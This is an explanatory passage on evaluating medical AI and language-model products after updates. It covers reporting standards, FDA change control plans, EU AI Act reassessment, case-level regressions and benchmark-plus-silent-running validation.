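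Studies of language models need to report further details. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* explains that older standards for prediction models assume fixed data with defined inputs and outputs, while a language model's answers depend on the prompt and settings. TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, adapts one of those standards to language models. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends reporting the model's version, the dates of use, the prompts and any changes the supplier announced. Where possible, researchers should also keep transcripts, because they may not be able to run the same model again.

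### Rechecking a system after an update

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one and how it will assess the effects. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* calls these pre-authorised, bounded updates. Similarly, European law requires a new assessment for substantial changes unless the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't settle exactly when a modified learning system needs reassessment.

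An update can cause problems even if it makes the system more accurate. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right and the new one gets 920. The new version may have corrected 60 errors and introduced 40 others. If doctors had learned to trust the system on cases like those 40, they may no longer check them carefully. A hospital should therefore find out which cases got worse, as well as whether overall accuracy improved. The hospital may also need a new threshold, because the same score can mean something different in the new version, as with Epic's sepsis model.

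Many medical products based on language models run on another company's model, which that company may change. In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no rules. The paper suggests that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

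The paper also proposes testing these products somewhat as medicine tests its trainees. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a product would first have to pass benchmarks of knowledge, safety and communication. The manufacturer would then confirm its performance in realistic conditions, using methods that range from tests on old patient records or silent running, in which doctors don't see the output, to a randomised trial. The benchmarks would be fairly easy to repeat after every update, and silent running could catch problems with local data. Neither measures how doctors respond to the new version, so after a major update a hospital should also compare how often doctors accept its correct advice with how often they accept its incorrect advice.
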